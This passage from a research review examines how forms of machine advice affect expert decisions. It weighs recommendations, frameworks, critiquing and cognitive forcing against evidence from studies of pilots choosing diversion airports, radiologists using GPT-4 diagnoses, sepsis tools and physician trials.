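Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk fields, including medicine and space flight, unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues add that commands may be better for an urgent problem such as a stall, even if they are sometimes wrong, but they still prefer status displays when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. A stall just before landing is urgent, and a wrong action could be disastrous, so their advice supports both options. The choice would then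 depend on how often the aid is right and how well the pilot can diagnose the problem alone.

### Help before the emergency

Another way to deal with time pressure is to provide the framework before the emergency begins. Even on an uneventful flight, pilots keep track of nearby airports in case they need to land at one. *Beyond Recommendations* tested "continuous support", which helps them do this throughout the flight. A tablet lists the surrounding airports with their runways, weather and other details. It highlights possible problems in yellow or red but never recommends an airport. In an emergency, the pilot selects the type of emergency and the highlights change accordingly. For example, a crosswind that is normally no concern may matter a great deal after an engine failure.

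Zhang and colleagues assigned 32 professional pilots to four groups of eight. The first group had only a plain table of airports, which they could open in an emergency. The second could open a table with up to three recommended airports. The third had continuous support, and the fourth had continuous support during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency. Each pilot flew three scenarios in an Airbus A320 simulator.

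In two of the scenarios, the type of support made almost no difference to the pilots' choices. After an engine failure on the way out of Geneva, 30 of the 32 chose Paris Charles de Gaulle. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and the European mainland, 31 chose Casablanca. The system also recommended Casablanca, but that can't explain the choice, since seven of the eight pilots with the plain table went there too. The researchers had expected more resistance to Casablanca because four other pilots they consulted beforehand had preferred to stay in Europe, but most pilots in the study cared more about landing ten minutes sooner.

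The third scenario tested for overreliance. About an hour before landing at Hamburg, pilots learned that a power cut had closed the airport. The system's first recommendation was Hanover, the usual alternative. But other aircraft bound for Hamburg would also head there, and in the real incident behind the scenario, Hanover had filled up. The system did not consider traffic. The researchers had told pilots that it considered only what appeared in the table, and pilots who raised the issue of traffic learned that Hanover was running out of space. Those who still chose Hanover had therefore not thought of traffic.

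| Support | Chose Hanover | Avoided Hanover because of traffic | Avoided it for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pilots who got recommendations were six times as likely to choose Hanover as those who got the plain table. This difference was statistically significant on the researchers' one-sided test, but the groups were so small that the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.92 to 39 times. Neither of the other two groups differed significantly from the plain-table group.

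The comparison between recommendations and continuous support is weaker still. Six of the eight pilots given recommendations made the flawed choice, compared with four of the eight given continuous support. If the two had the same effect, groups of this size would still differ by at least that much about 60% of the time. The study is reasonable evidence that recommendations can make pilots overlook something, but very weak evidence that continuous support is safer.

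The pilots' reasons also complicate the case for continuous support. Three pilots with continuous support thought of the traffic, compared with two who got recommendations and five who got both. The two in the recommendations group had ignored the recommendations and come up with their own options. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that forward reasoning helps people think beyond the limits of a system. That is plausible, but careful pilots may simply have been more likely both to ignore the recommendations and to think of the traffic.

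The coloured highlights may explain why continuous support did not do better. Some airports, including Berlin, had slightly wet runways, which the system marked in red. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wetness in a few words or did not mention it. Many pilots who saw the highlights also considered the runways safe, but found the red hard to ignore. One said he had looked at Hanover for this reason, although he knew that Berlin's runway was fine. Each red mark is a small verdict about one fact, so a pilot who looks for the airport with the fewest marks is close to following a recommendation.

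### Which kind of help was faster?

In Zhang and colleagues' study, pilots with recommendations decided no faster than those with continuous support, although people often defend recommendations as a way to save time. After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided an average of 85 seconds faster than those with the plain table. The average gain was 99 seconds with continuous support and 119 seconds with both. In the other two scenarios, no form of support produced a significant improvement over the plain table.

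Information and recommendations together helped most after the heart attack. Pilots given both decided 82 seconds sooner than those given recommendations alone, although the interval ran from about six seconds slower to 170 seconds faster. Many of the pilots given both had already settled on Casablanca in case of an emergency, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Pilots given recommendations alone had to start by checking the system's answer. A recommendation may save more time for an expert who already has an answer than for one who does not.

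This preparation was less useful when the emergency was not what pilots had prepared for. After the engine failure, they spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved a long way. In the Hamburg scenario, they had mostly prepared for an urgent landing, but they needed to find a convenient airport near their destination. They also had no reason to hurry, and the four groups took about the same amount of time.

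Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Thirty of the 32 pilots said the main benefit was a quick overview of information they normally have to collect from several places. The plain table already provided this overview, but six pilots found it overwhelming to see everything at once. Showing only some of the information is therefore useful, though it gives the system more influence over what pilots notice.

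Seventeen pilots also asked what the figures included, such as whether the fuel remaining at an airport counted the final reserve. These questions matter for frameworks because an expert who misunderstands a number can make a bad decision even if her reasoning is sound. A few pilots tested their own ideas by changing the system's criteria to see whether it would recommend their preferred airport. One reconsidered his choice when he could not get the system to recommend it.

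The scenarios were realistic, but each pilot flew alone. Airliners normally have two pilots, and a colleague might have thought of the traffic. The recommendations came from a scoring formula that the researchers tuned by hand. A modern AI system could probably allow for traffic at Hanover, which would fix this error, but the pilots' behaviour would still matter whenever a better system left out something else.

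### Where the costs rise

These studies are too small to show when a machine's help becomes risky as it moves from giving information to choosing an action. In 2014, the psychologist Linda Onnasch and three colleagues looked for that point in 18 experiments, including Sarter and Schroeder's. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers counted a system as more automated if it took over more of a given function or went further along the sequence from gathering information to carrying out an action.

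The experiments measured performance in different ways, so Onnasch's team compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if performance always improves as automation increases and −1 if it always gets worse. The average was +0.51 when the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. The researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree has further to fall. People with more automation also tended to be less aware of what was going on (−0.29).

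The trade-off was much sharper in six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation for choosing an action, with an average of +0.68 when the automation worked and −0.90 when it broke down. The researchers suggest that people who choose actions themselves stay aware enough of the situation to take over when the automation fails. If so, the harm from a breakdown rises most steeply at roughly the point where an adviser goes from giving frameworks to giving verdicts. However, the researchers found no degree of automation low enough to provide the benefits without risk, so frameworks probably carry some of the same risk.

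The figure of −0.90 is less reliable than it looks. It seems to come from only two of the six experiments, both by researchers from the same Berlin group, because the others did not test what happened when people had to take over. It also describes how consistently performance fell, not how far. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts. A breakdown also differs from bad advice, because a person whose automation stops working usually knows she must take over, while a physician who reads a wrong diagnosis may have no sign that anything has failed.

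Later researchers have disputed whether the effect applies to experts. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested expert operators on realistic control tasks in a full-scale simulator and did not find the effect. They had argued in an earlier exchange that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, so performance in them is hard to predict from experiments.

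Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that problems with the simulation and the measurements weakened this conclusion. They also accepted that the original analysis had included few real operators in complex settings. One study that finds no effect cannot rule it out, but experiments with students are also a poor basis for predicting the size of the effect in a cockpit or a hospital. Sarter and Schroeder's result is useful here because their participants were working pilots, and wrong commands harmed their performance more than wrong diagnoses did.

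A more recent experiment again found a disadvantage to higher-degree automation. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), participants directed simulated air traffic with automation that helped them detect conflicts between aircraft. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict, participants with the lower degree of automation stepped in faster than those with the higher degree.

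## Do clinicians decide better with one answer, a list of possibilities or the reasoning?

The designers of the pilots' tools had to build each form of help separately, but a language model can present the same case as a single answer, a list of possibilities or a step-by-step argument if its instructions are changed. This makes the forms easier to compare. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that compared them among 101 US radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years of medical experience.

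### Three prompts for the same patient

Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, for a total of 2,020 diagnoses. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, and left the model's errors in.

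When prompted to "Diagnose the patient", GPT-4 gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. When asked to list and explain diagnoses, it gave five in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. When asked to explain step by step, it gave one diagnosis and the reasoning that led to it. Only the list resembles a framework, because the other two responses each end in one conclusion and are therefore verdicts.

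| Output | Radiologists | Cases where the top diagnosis was right | Gain in accuracy over no AI | Adopted the top diagnosis when right | Adopted it when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 24 | 15 of 20 | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 30 | 13 of 20 | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 16 of 20 | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two columns reflect whether the explanation beside the diagnosis was correct. Only the gain from reasoning was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 19.2 points. Reasoning beat the list by 9.7 points and the single diagnosis by 7.2, although the lower end of the interval for the second comparison was just 0.3.

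### A verdict with company

The radiologists who saw a list of possible diagnoses adopted the top entry nearly as often when it was wrong as when it was right, even though the list left the choice to them. Those who saw a single diagnosis adopted right answers about three times as often as wrong ones.

An example from Spitzer and colleagues may help explain this. A 59-year-old woman had pain in an eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket, and signs of cancer in her liver, lymph nodes and spine. She had a uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. GPT-4's list put "metastatic carcinoma" first, labelled it the best fit, and explained why lymphoma, sarcoma and two inflammatory conditions were less likely. A radiologist who reads those explanations has in effect read an argument for the first entry, so a ranked list like this works much like a single answer.

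The list did not include melanoma, although the single diagnosis and the step-by-step reasoning both did. The right diagnosis was first on the list in 13 of the 20 cases, second in three and missing in four. The third, fourth and fifth entries were never right, but they may have made the list look thorough. Spitzer and colleagues cite research from the 1970s by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and others on how people judge whether a diagram of possible causes is complete. They infer that a longer list creates a stronger illusion that nothing is missing. LMU Munich's *Medical diagnoses* (2026), a press release about the trial, warns that this could discourage doctors from thinking beyond the list in rare or complex cases.

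That illusion would explain why radiologists overlook a diagnosis missing from the list, but not why they would pass over a correct one ranked second. The ranking is a more likely cause of that mistake. For the man with chest pain, a list that ranks acute coronary syndrome above aortic dissection could do as much harm as a single wrong answer, even though it includes the right diagnosis.

Doctors do not always choose the first diagnosis on a list, however. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits. Clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list in 84.2% of visits and its top diagnosis in 60.9%, so in nearly a quarter they chose a lower-ranked one. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, and the clinicians could see the list when they chose.

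Two smaller sources of evidence are also more favourable to lists. *DiagLink* (2026) tested a system that shows the patient's history alongside possible diagnoses, with the reasoning and a likelihood score for each, and found no noticeable anchoring. Physicians trusted the correct diagnoses more than the incorrect ones. But the system also gave correct diagnoses higher scores, so physicians could have shown the same pattern by simply following the scores.

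In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), raters diagnosed 100 eye cases before and after reading a structured response from AMIE, a medical AI from Google. AMIE was about as accurate as the raters, yet they placed the right diagnosis higher in their lists after reading its response. Their agreement on the leading diagnosis rose from 66% to 77%. That increase is good if the raters were converging on the right diagnosis, but anchoring on the same AI response would also make them agree more.

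Spitzer's trial is evidence against ranked lists but only weak evidence against frameworks in general, because it did not test an unranked list or a list that gave the evidence for and against each diagnosis without favouring any.

### How much of the gain came from the format?

The three prompts changed GPT-4's answers as well as how they were presented. GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis in one more case with step-by-step reasoning than with a single answer, and in three more than when it listed possibilities, counting only the first on the list. Each case is equal to five percentage points. Differences in the model's accuracy could therefore explain up to five points of the 7.2-point gap in clinicians' accuracy between reasoning and the single answer, and the whole gap between reasoning and the list.

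Spitzer and colleagues defend this design as realistic, because changing the prompt in practice also changes how often the model is right. The trial is therefore a reasonable guide to choosing a prompt for GPT-4, but a poorer one to what a doctor should see, because a system could work through a case step by step and then display the result in any of the three forms.

After the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a right diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with reasoning as with the single answer, and 2.8 times as high as with the list. But the advantage of reasoning disappeared in cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy in those cases was 95.8% with the list, 94.0% with reasoning, 89.6% with the single answer and 77.6% without AI.

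These percentages fit a set of eight cases, and GPT-4 must have got nearly all of them right for accuracy to be that high. The comparison suggests that reasoning has no special advantage when GPT-4 is right, but it left out most of the cases GPT-4 got wrong, which are needed to test whether reasoning helps doctors when GPT-4 is wrong.

Some of the paper's adjusted figures are inconsistent. On those matched cases, the text gives the single-answer group's accuracy as both 89.58% and 77.60%, and 77.60% is also the control group's accuracy. The figures adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills conflict too. The text first gives the gain from reasoning over no AI as 15.1 points, then as 7.0 points. It also gives 7.0 points, with identical confidence intervals, as the gain from reasoning over the single answer. The gain over the list is given as 3.9 points.

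The most likely explanation is that 7.0 and 3.9 are mislabeled and are the gains of the single answer and the list over no AI, since they are similar to the unadjusted gains of 5.0 and 2.5. If so, the text doesn't compare the formats with this adjustment. If the labels are correct, the advantage of reasoning over the other two formats was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment. The evidence that reasoning is better than no AI is stronger than the evidence that it is better than the other formats.

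Even that gain shrank to 4.6 points when the researchers adjusted for decision time and the length of the outputs and answers, while the list became 4.8 points worse than no AI. This adjustment is hard to interpret because the format largely determined the length. The single answer averaged about 63 words, the reasoning 189 and the list 209. A lack of text therefore doesn't explain the list's poor results, although its words were spread over five diagnoses.

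Spitzer and colleagues think that reasoning helped because it let radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists adopted about 30% of the wrong diagnoses when GPT-4 gave its full reasoning, and about the same share when it gave a single answer. Reasoning helped them reject errors only in comparison with the list, and GPT-4 made errors on different cases in each format, so the three groups were not judging the same errors. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistakes unaided, as many physicians did in the Spanish trial of a diagnostic assistant.

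A good explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a 2026 study in which ten readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions from GPT-5 or GPT-4o. Better rationales made readers more likely to accept suggestions, whether correct or wrong. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), written explanations also increased overreliance among 85 healthcare practitioners.

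The GPT-4 model that Spitzer and colleagues used dates from February 2024, and a current model would probably put the right diagnosis first more often. That could improve radiologists' decisions most when they see a list, because they followed its top entry so readily. Spitzer and colleagues accept that lists may suit more accurate models.

### Suggesting the next test

The radiologists rated the three kinds of output about equally helpful, so their ratings did not reveal the differences in their performance. Most research on what clinicians want from a machine before it reaches a conclusion relies on such opinions, so it can show which designs clinicians might use but not which ones lead to better decisions.

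Shao Zhang (not the Zhang of the pilot studies), Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed five physicians and a nurse who had used a sepsis alert built into their hospital's records software. The alert calculates a risk score and warns staff when the score passes a threshold. All six had come to ignore it. They complained that it was often wrong and gave no explanation they could find and no advice on what to do next. An emergency physician said the alert came so late that doctors who relied on it would be three to four hours behind.

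Some of these complaints are about a bad verdict rather than verdicts in general. The clinicians might have accepted an earlier, more accurate alert. But they also wanted help at a different stage, such as a reminder to consider sepsis or advice on which laboratory tests to order.

The researchers therefore built SepsisLab, a prototype that forecasts a patient's risk over the next four hours, shows how uncertain the forecast is, and suggests up to five missing tests that would make it more certain. To rank the tests, the system fills in the missing results with plausible values many times and calculates the risk each time. The spread of these risks is its uncertainty, *U*. It then repeats the calculation with one test, *i*, set to each of 500 possible values, and averages the spreads to get *U*ᵢ, the uncertainty likely to remain after that test. The test with the largest expected reduction,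 *U* − *U*ᵢ, ranks first. Clinicians can also select a test and see how its result might change the forecast before they order it.

The same six clinicians then tried the prototype on ten patient records in sessions of about 30 minutes. All of them liked the suggested tests, and some said the system felt less like a competitor. One physician said, "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs." This response suggests that a doctor might follow a recommended test as uncritically as a recommended diagnosis.

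Zhang and colleagues measured only the model's performance. They used AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk than one without it. The AUC was 0.79 when the model had no laboratory results, 0.89 when it could request the 9.6% of results most useful to it, and 0.90 when it had them all. A few well-chosen tests were therefore almost as useful to the model as a full set, though the same may not be true for doctors.

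The clinicians preferred a verdict that came with its uncertainty and a way to reduce that uncertainty. They were not choosing between a framework and a verdict, because SepsisLab also kept the risk score.

### Small cues that change a plan

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, by Sivaraman and colleagues, came closer to observing how such information affects thinking. The researchers first followed six intensive care teams on their morning rounds. They then asked 25 fellows, doctors in the last stage of specialist training, to think aloud while planning treatment for four complicated sepsis patients. Each fellow worked without AI for one patient and used a different interface for each of the other three. The seven interfaces contained various combinations of the eight types of cue.

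Just naming a treatment could change a fellow's plan. All the AI interfaces for one patient mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 fellows who saw an interface, 12 considered diuretics and nine gave them. Only one of the six fellows without AI considered them. If the interfaces had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 6% of the time. Some interfaces favoured particular treatments, but the researchers found that mentioning a treatment could prompt fellows to consider it, whatever else the AI displayed about it.

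The patient's real doctors had not given diuretics, though nobody knows which choice was better. A framework can therefore influence experts without recommending anything. One fellow asked, "why do I even have to look at C and D?" and wanted the system to remove unreasonable treatments, which would give it even more influence.

A cue could also lead doctors away from the treatment the system's data supported. For another patient, one interface highlighted a history of heart valve disease, which might make extra fluid dangerous. Four of the five fellows who saw this looked for more evidence, decided that the problem had resolved, and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid, although the system's data supported giving less. By contrast, features that made a patient typical of similar cases did not visibly influence anyone's reasoning.

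Information about other doctors' choices strongly influenced the fellows. Four times, a fellow dropped a plan after learning that few clinicians had done the same for similar patients. This could correct an eccentric decision, but could also discourage a good but unusual one. Fellows often rejected explicit recommendations, and rarely accepted one that contradicted their first assessment.

The fellows' stated preferences depended on the type of decision. Where guidelines were clear, they wanted the AI only to confirm that they were following them. Where practice varied, as in how much fluid to give, they wanted concrete evidence about similar patients. Sivaraman and colleagues found that cues changed doctors' reasoning, but did not measure whether any cue improved their decisions.

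### Clinicians who wanted one clear choice

*From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 US clinicians, half of them trainees, in 90-minute video sessions. The clinicians worked through two difficult cases based on real patient records and could consult a language model by text. Five of them also reviewed 14 mock-ups of visual displays. The clinicians only discussed the third form of interaction, voice, which they thought would be useful for taking notes but not for supporting decisions, because they could not skim spoken advice.

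The model could discuss the cases in depth, but clinicians used it to look up facts, such as a drug dose, in 86% of the encounters. In 70% they scanned the answer instead of reading it all. One hospital doctor was looking for "the part that tells me if what I'm doing is okay". This is a problem for advice that depends on doctors reading a careful argument.

Advice that expresses uncertainty can also frustrate clinicians who want a single answer. When the model ranked diagnoses as "most likely", "less likely" and "rare but possible", one clinician asked, "Okay, but which one would you actually do?" Others objected to percentages, and one said that a confidence of 63% did not correspond to any decision they actually made. Clinicians who turn a ranked list into a single choice would behave much like Spitzer's radiologists.

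Yet the most popular mock-up was full of numbers. It gave each antibiotic a match score and let clinicians switch between priorities such as safety and coverage, the range of bacteria a drug works against. Clinicians liked displays that showed all the relevant factors at once and made the leading option obvious. They may have objected mainly to numbers that left them without a clear choice.

These preferences seem to conflict with those of the six sepsis clinicians, who welcomed a display of uncertainty. The difference may be that SepsisLab also showed them which tests would reduce the uncertainty, whereas a clinician choosing an antibiotic had to commit to one. Some fellows in Sivaraman's study likewise responded to a middling risk score by giving a small amount of fluid to see how the patient reacted.

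Rahdari and colleagues did not measure whether the clinicians' decisions were right, so the clinicians' preference for one clear choice does not show that it is safe. They did find that clinicians' habits could change. In part of the study, five clinicians had to write a note to a specialist, with a summary of the case and a question, and use it as their prompt. They engaged more critically with the answer than the seven who typed whatever they liked, and checked whether it addressed the main problem and fitted the constraints they had described. With so few people in each group, the difference may reflect the individuals involved, but writing the note also made the clinicians think the case through before they saw the AI's answer.

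## Does it help if the expert answers first and the machine responds?

Designers can build a system that shows the expert the machine's view only after she commits to an answer. She can still get the machine's verdict, but by then she has already reasoned forward from the facts. Pilots in the study of diversions suggested something similar, with recommendations coming last.

This compromise has two main versions. In critiquing, the machine looks for errors in the expert's answer. In cognitive forcing, the machine's advice may stay the same, but the design makes people think before they see or accept it.

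### From overriding to critiquing

Critiquing systems grew out of doctors' irritation with verdicts from machines. *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a review for Canada's defence research agency, describes ONCOCIN, an early medical system that proposed treatment plans. Physicians complained most often about having to override its suggestions. Since their own plans often differed only slightly from the program's, the designers let the physician enter a plan first and programmed ONCOCIN to mention only differences that mattered.

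In *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, a 1993 article, critique includes suggesting improvements, pointing out risks and setting out alternatives, as well as finding fault.

Irandoust distinguishes two ways for a program to produce a critique. A comparative critic works out its own answer and reports how the expert's differs. An analytical critic has no answer of its own and checks the expert's against rules and constraints. For the man with chest pain, a comparative critic would report that its diagnosis was "aortic dissection", not the physician's "acute coronary syndrome", so she would still get a verdict, but only after making her own diagnosis. An analytical critic would instead give her a framework, showing that her diagnosis leaves the weak left pulse unexplained.

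Comparative critics do badly where several good answers exist, because they may report a sound plan as a mistake just because it differs from their own. They can also lead people to make their work more like the machine's. Analytical critics avoid these problems and need less knowledge. One for kitchen design had only 24 rules, yet it helped both amateurs and professionals. But a critic with 24 rules will miss a lot, and a user who assumes the work is fine whenever the critic raises no objection will make errors of omission. Some researchers Irandoust cites doubt that such partial knowledge is much use in medical diagnosis.

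### The blood-bank assistant

The best-known test of critiquing in medicine used a narrow diagnostic task. Before a transfusion, a laboratory technologist must check whether the patient's blood contains antibodies that would attack the donated red cells. She mixes the patient's serum with several samples of red cells, each carrying a known set of antigens (markers on the cell surface), and works out from the pattern of reactions which antibodies the patient has. The patient may have several, and the reactions caused by one can mask those caused by another.

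Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, describe a program that monitored technologists as they did this. Irandoust lists its five checks:

1. Wrong steps. The program looked for slips and mistakes, such as ruling out an antibody that the results did not exclude.
2. Missed steps, such as failing to rule out an antibody that the results did exclude.
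3. An incomplete protocol. Technologists were supposed to have independent, converging evidence against every antibody they had not confirmed.
4. An answer at odds with the data, for example because it left a reaction unexplained or did not fit the pattern that such antibodies usually produce.
5. An answer at odds with prior probability. A patient with Rh-negative blood very rarely has an antibody called anti-E and no others. Red cells with the E antigen nearly always carry the D antigen too, which Rh-negative people lack, so someone who has reacted to one has usually met both.

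AIDA therefore checked the technologist's method as well as her conclusion. If she had ruled out an antibody on poor evidence, AIDA could alert her while she still remembered her reasoning.

In a controlled evaluation that Guerlain's team published in 1999, one group of technologists used AIDA and another had no decision support. Across four cases, the AIDA group misdiagnosed far less often (p < 0.000005), and it made no misdiagnoses in three of them.

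Guerlain and colleagues chose the fourth case because AIDA's knowledge was inadequate for it, and they found only a "trend" towards better performance on it. A trend on one case is weak evidence of a benefit, but it contrasts with the flight-planning experiment, in which more pilots chose a poor route when the computer had suggested it. Guerlain and colleagues explain that people who do the task themselves have a basis for judging the computer's reasoning. For example, a technologist who has just worked through the reactions can tell when a criticism makes no sense.

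That evaluation compared critiquing with no help, so it cannot show whether critiquing is better than a verdict. Irandoust describes another, more relevant study by Guerlain's group, which compared a computer that critiqued technologists' work with one that did the task for them. When the computer's knowledge was adequate, the two groups' error rates did not differ significantly. In a case where it was inadequate, misdiagnosis was 29% higher with the automated version.

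Automation did harm at every skill level, perhaps for different reasons. Technologists who did not know the computer's strategy could not tell that it was wrong for this case, while those who knew it well may have stopped checking. Critiquing apparently had no downside in ordinary cases and helped when a case was beyond the computer's competence, but only one case tested that benefit.

People may also learn from feedback on their own reasoning. *The Transfusion Medicine Tutor* reports a study of 30 students learning the same task from a computer tutor. Students who used all its teaching functions went from 0% correct on a first case to between 80% and 93% on later ones, while those with a passive version went from 7% to 27%. The first group also had an instructor available to help, so the software may not explain all of the difference.

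### Experts who defend their answers

Committing to an answer can also make an expert less willing to give it up. In a simulation that Irandoust describes, human reviewers played the part of a critiquing system and commented on general practitioners' decisions. The doctors mostly welcomed the comments, but in some cases they strongly disagreed with a comment even though they agreed it was relevant.

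They may have been right to disagree. But Irandoust also cites research in which people readily accepted information that fit their beliefs and searched hard for flaws in information that challenged them. The physician who has written "acute coronary syndrome" may dismiss the weak pulse as a hurried nurse's mistake. Answering first protects her judgement from the machine's errors, but it can also keep her from correcting her own.

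Timing affects how hard it is to accept a criticism. Designers who had to request criticism often waited until changes were difficult to make, whereas unrequested criticism interrupted people who were concentrating. One group of researchers therefore advised offering criticism after a doubtful choice if later choices were likely to depend on it. In the chest-pain case, the machine would respond after the physician enters her diagnosis and before she prescribes the antiplatelet drugs.

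### Making people think first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing on 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten.

A simulated AI suggested what to replace and offered four substitutes, listing each one's carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity. In a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. A careful participant could catch the mistake by looking at the photograph.

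The researchers tried three forcing designs. In one, people answered alone and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while an on-screen message described the AI as processing the image. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation at once, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was uncertain. The researchers also tested a version without AI. Each participant used two designs.

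| Design | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | n/a |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But people under forcing still followed about half of the wrong suggestions, and they did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI.

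Forcing also produced no overall gain. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 67% of the time with forcing. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this loss cancelled most of the benefit forcing had when the AI was wrong. The loss could easily be due to chance. If it is real, and people would react the same way to a better AI, forcing would reduce average accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time. The reason to use forcing with a highly accurate adviser would then be to catch rare, serious errors.

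The three forcing designs (answering first, waiting half a minute, and clicking a button) did not differ significantly, so the experiment is stronger evidence for making people pause than for making them commit to an answer first.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people disliked the designs that helped them most, but the evidence is mainly correlational. When the AI was wrong, participants tended to do better if they trusted the system less, liked it less and found the task harder. Some of this may be because people who notice an AI's mistakes have good reason to trust it less. Asked on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system frequently, people gave the forcing designs 3.62 on average and the ordinary ones 3.78, which was not a significant difference, though they found the forcing designs more complex.

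The dislike was clearer among people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy mental effort. They rated the forcing designs significantly lower for both trust and preference, but they also benefited most from them. When the AI was wrong, the share of questions on which they got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11%. Among everyone else it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. If the same is true of professionals, a hospital that asked the doctors who most enjoy mental effort which design they preferred might choose one that helps them less.

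Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only for decisions it is likely to improve, such as those where the AI is uncertain. This would reduce the annoyance but would not help with errors the AI makes confidently.

Replacing pasta in a photograph is very different from treating a patient. Professionals know more about their subject than these participants did and have stronger reasons to be careful, but they also have less time and more practice at judging quickly. They too seem to anchor on advice they see first, as physicians did in the study from Columbia's informatics department. Researchers would need to compare the two orders directly to learn whether professionals make better decisions when they answer first.

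### Physicians before and after the AI

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. They had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Physicians who did not know where each answer came from scored the results.

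The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. It analysed the case, then showed where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the physician's and criticised each diagnosis. It could also discuss the case. In the "AI-first" group, 27 physicians could use it from the start. In the "AI-second" group, 43 physicians wrote their own answers using conventional resources such as medical databases and Google, then consulted the AI and revised or kept their answers.

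Physicians scored 85% with AI first, 82% with AI second and 75% with conventional resources alone. The 75% is the AI-second group's score before they used AI. Some of their improvement may come from looking at the case a second time, which nobody in the trial did without AI.

The three-point difference in favour of AI first could be chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 in favour of AI first. The trial could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more, so it cannot show that the two orders are equally good. But a large overall advantage for having the expert answer first is unlikely, at least with this system.

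On final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most directly, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This result is less certain than it looks because the researchers used a t-test, which treats every case as independent, although each physician completed about four. If the difference is real, anchoring may have helped the AI-first group, since the AI alone scored about 90% and physicians who stayed close to its answers would usually have improved their scores.

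In the AI-second group, consulting the AI improved physicians' scores on these decisions about four times as often as it lowered them. Scores rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 (8%) and stayed the same in 83. All but one of the falls were by a single point out of four.

Nobody can make the same count for the AI-first group, because those physicians never recorded what they would have decided alone. A hospital that has physicians answer first and keeps those answers can see when its AI leads them to worse decisions, and whether their unaided judgement is declining.

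Answering first took slightly longer, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631. The gap was not significant, but it grew to about a minute and a half when the researchers left out six physicians in the AI-second group who had not followed the procedure.

An earlier trial by some of the same researchers used the same cases and found that ordinary GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' scores. Everett and colleagues credit the new system's collaborative design for the difference. But the two groups of physicians also differed, with 32% using generative AI for the first time in the earlier trial, compared with 8% in the new one.

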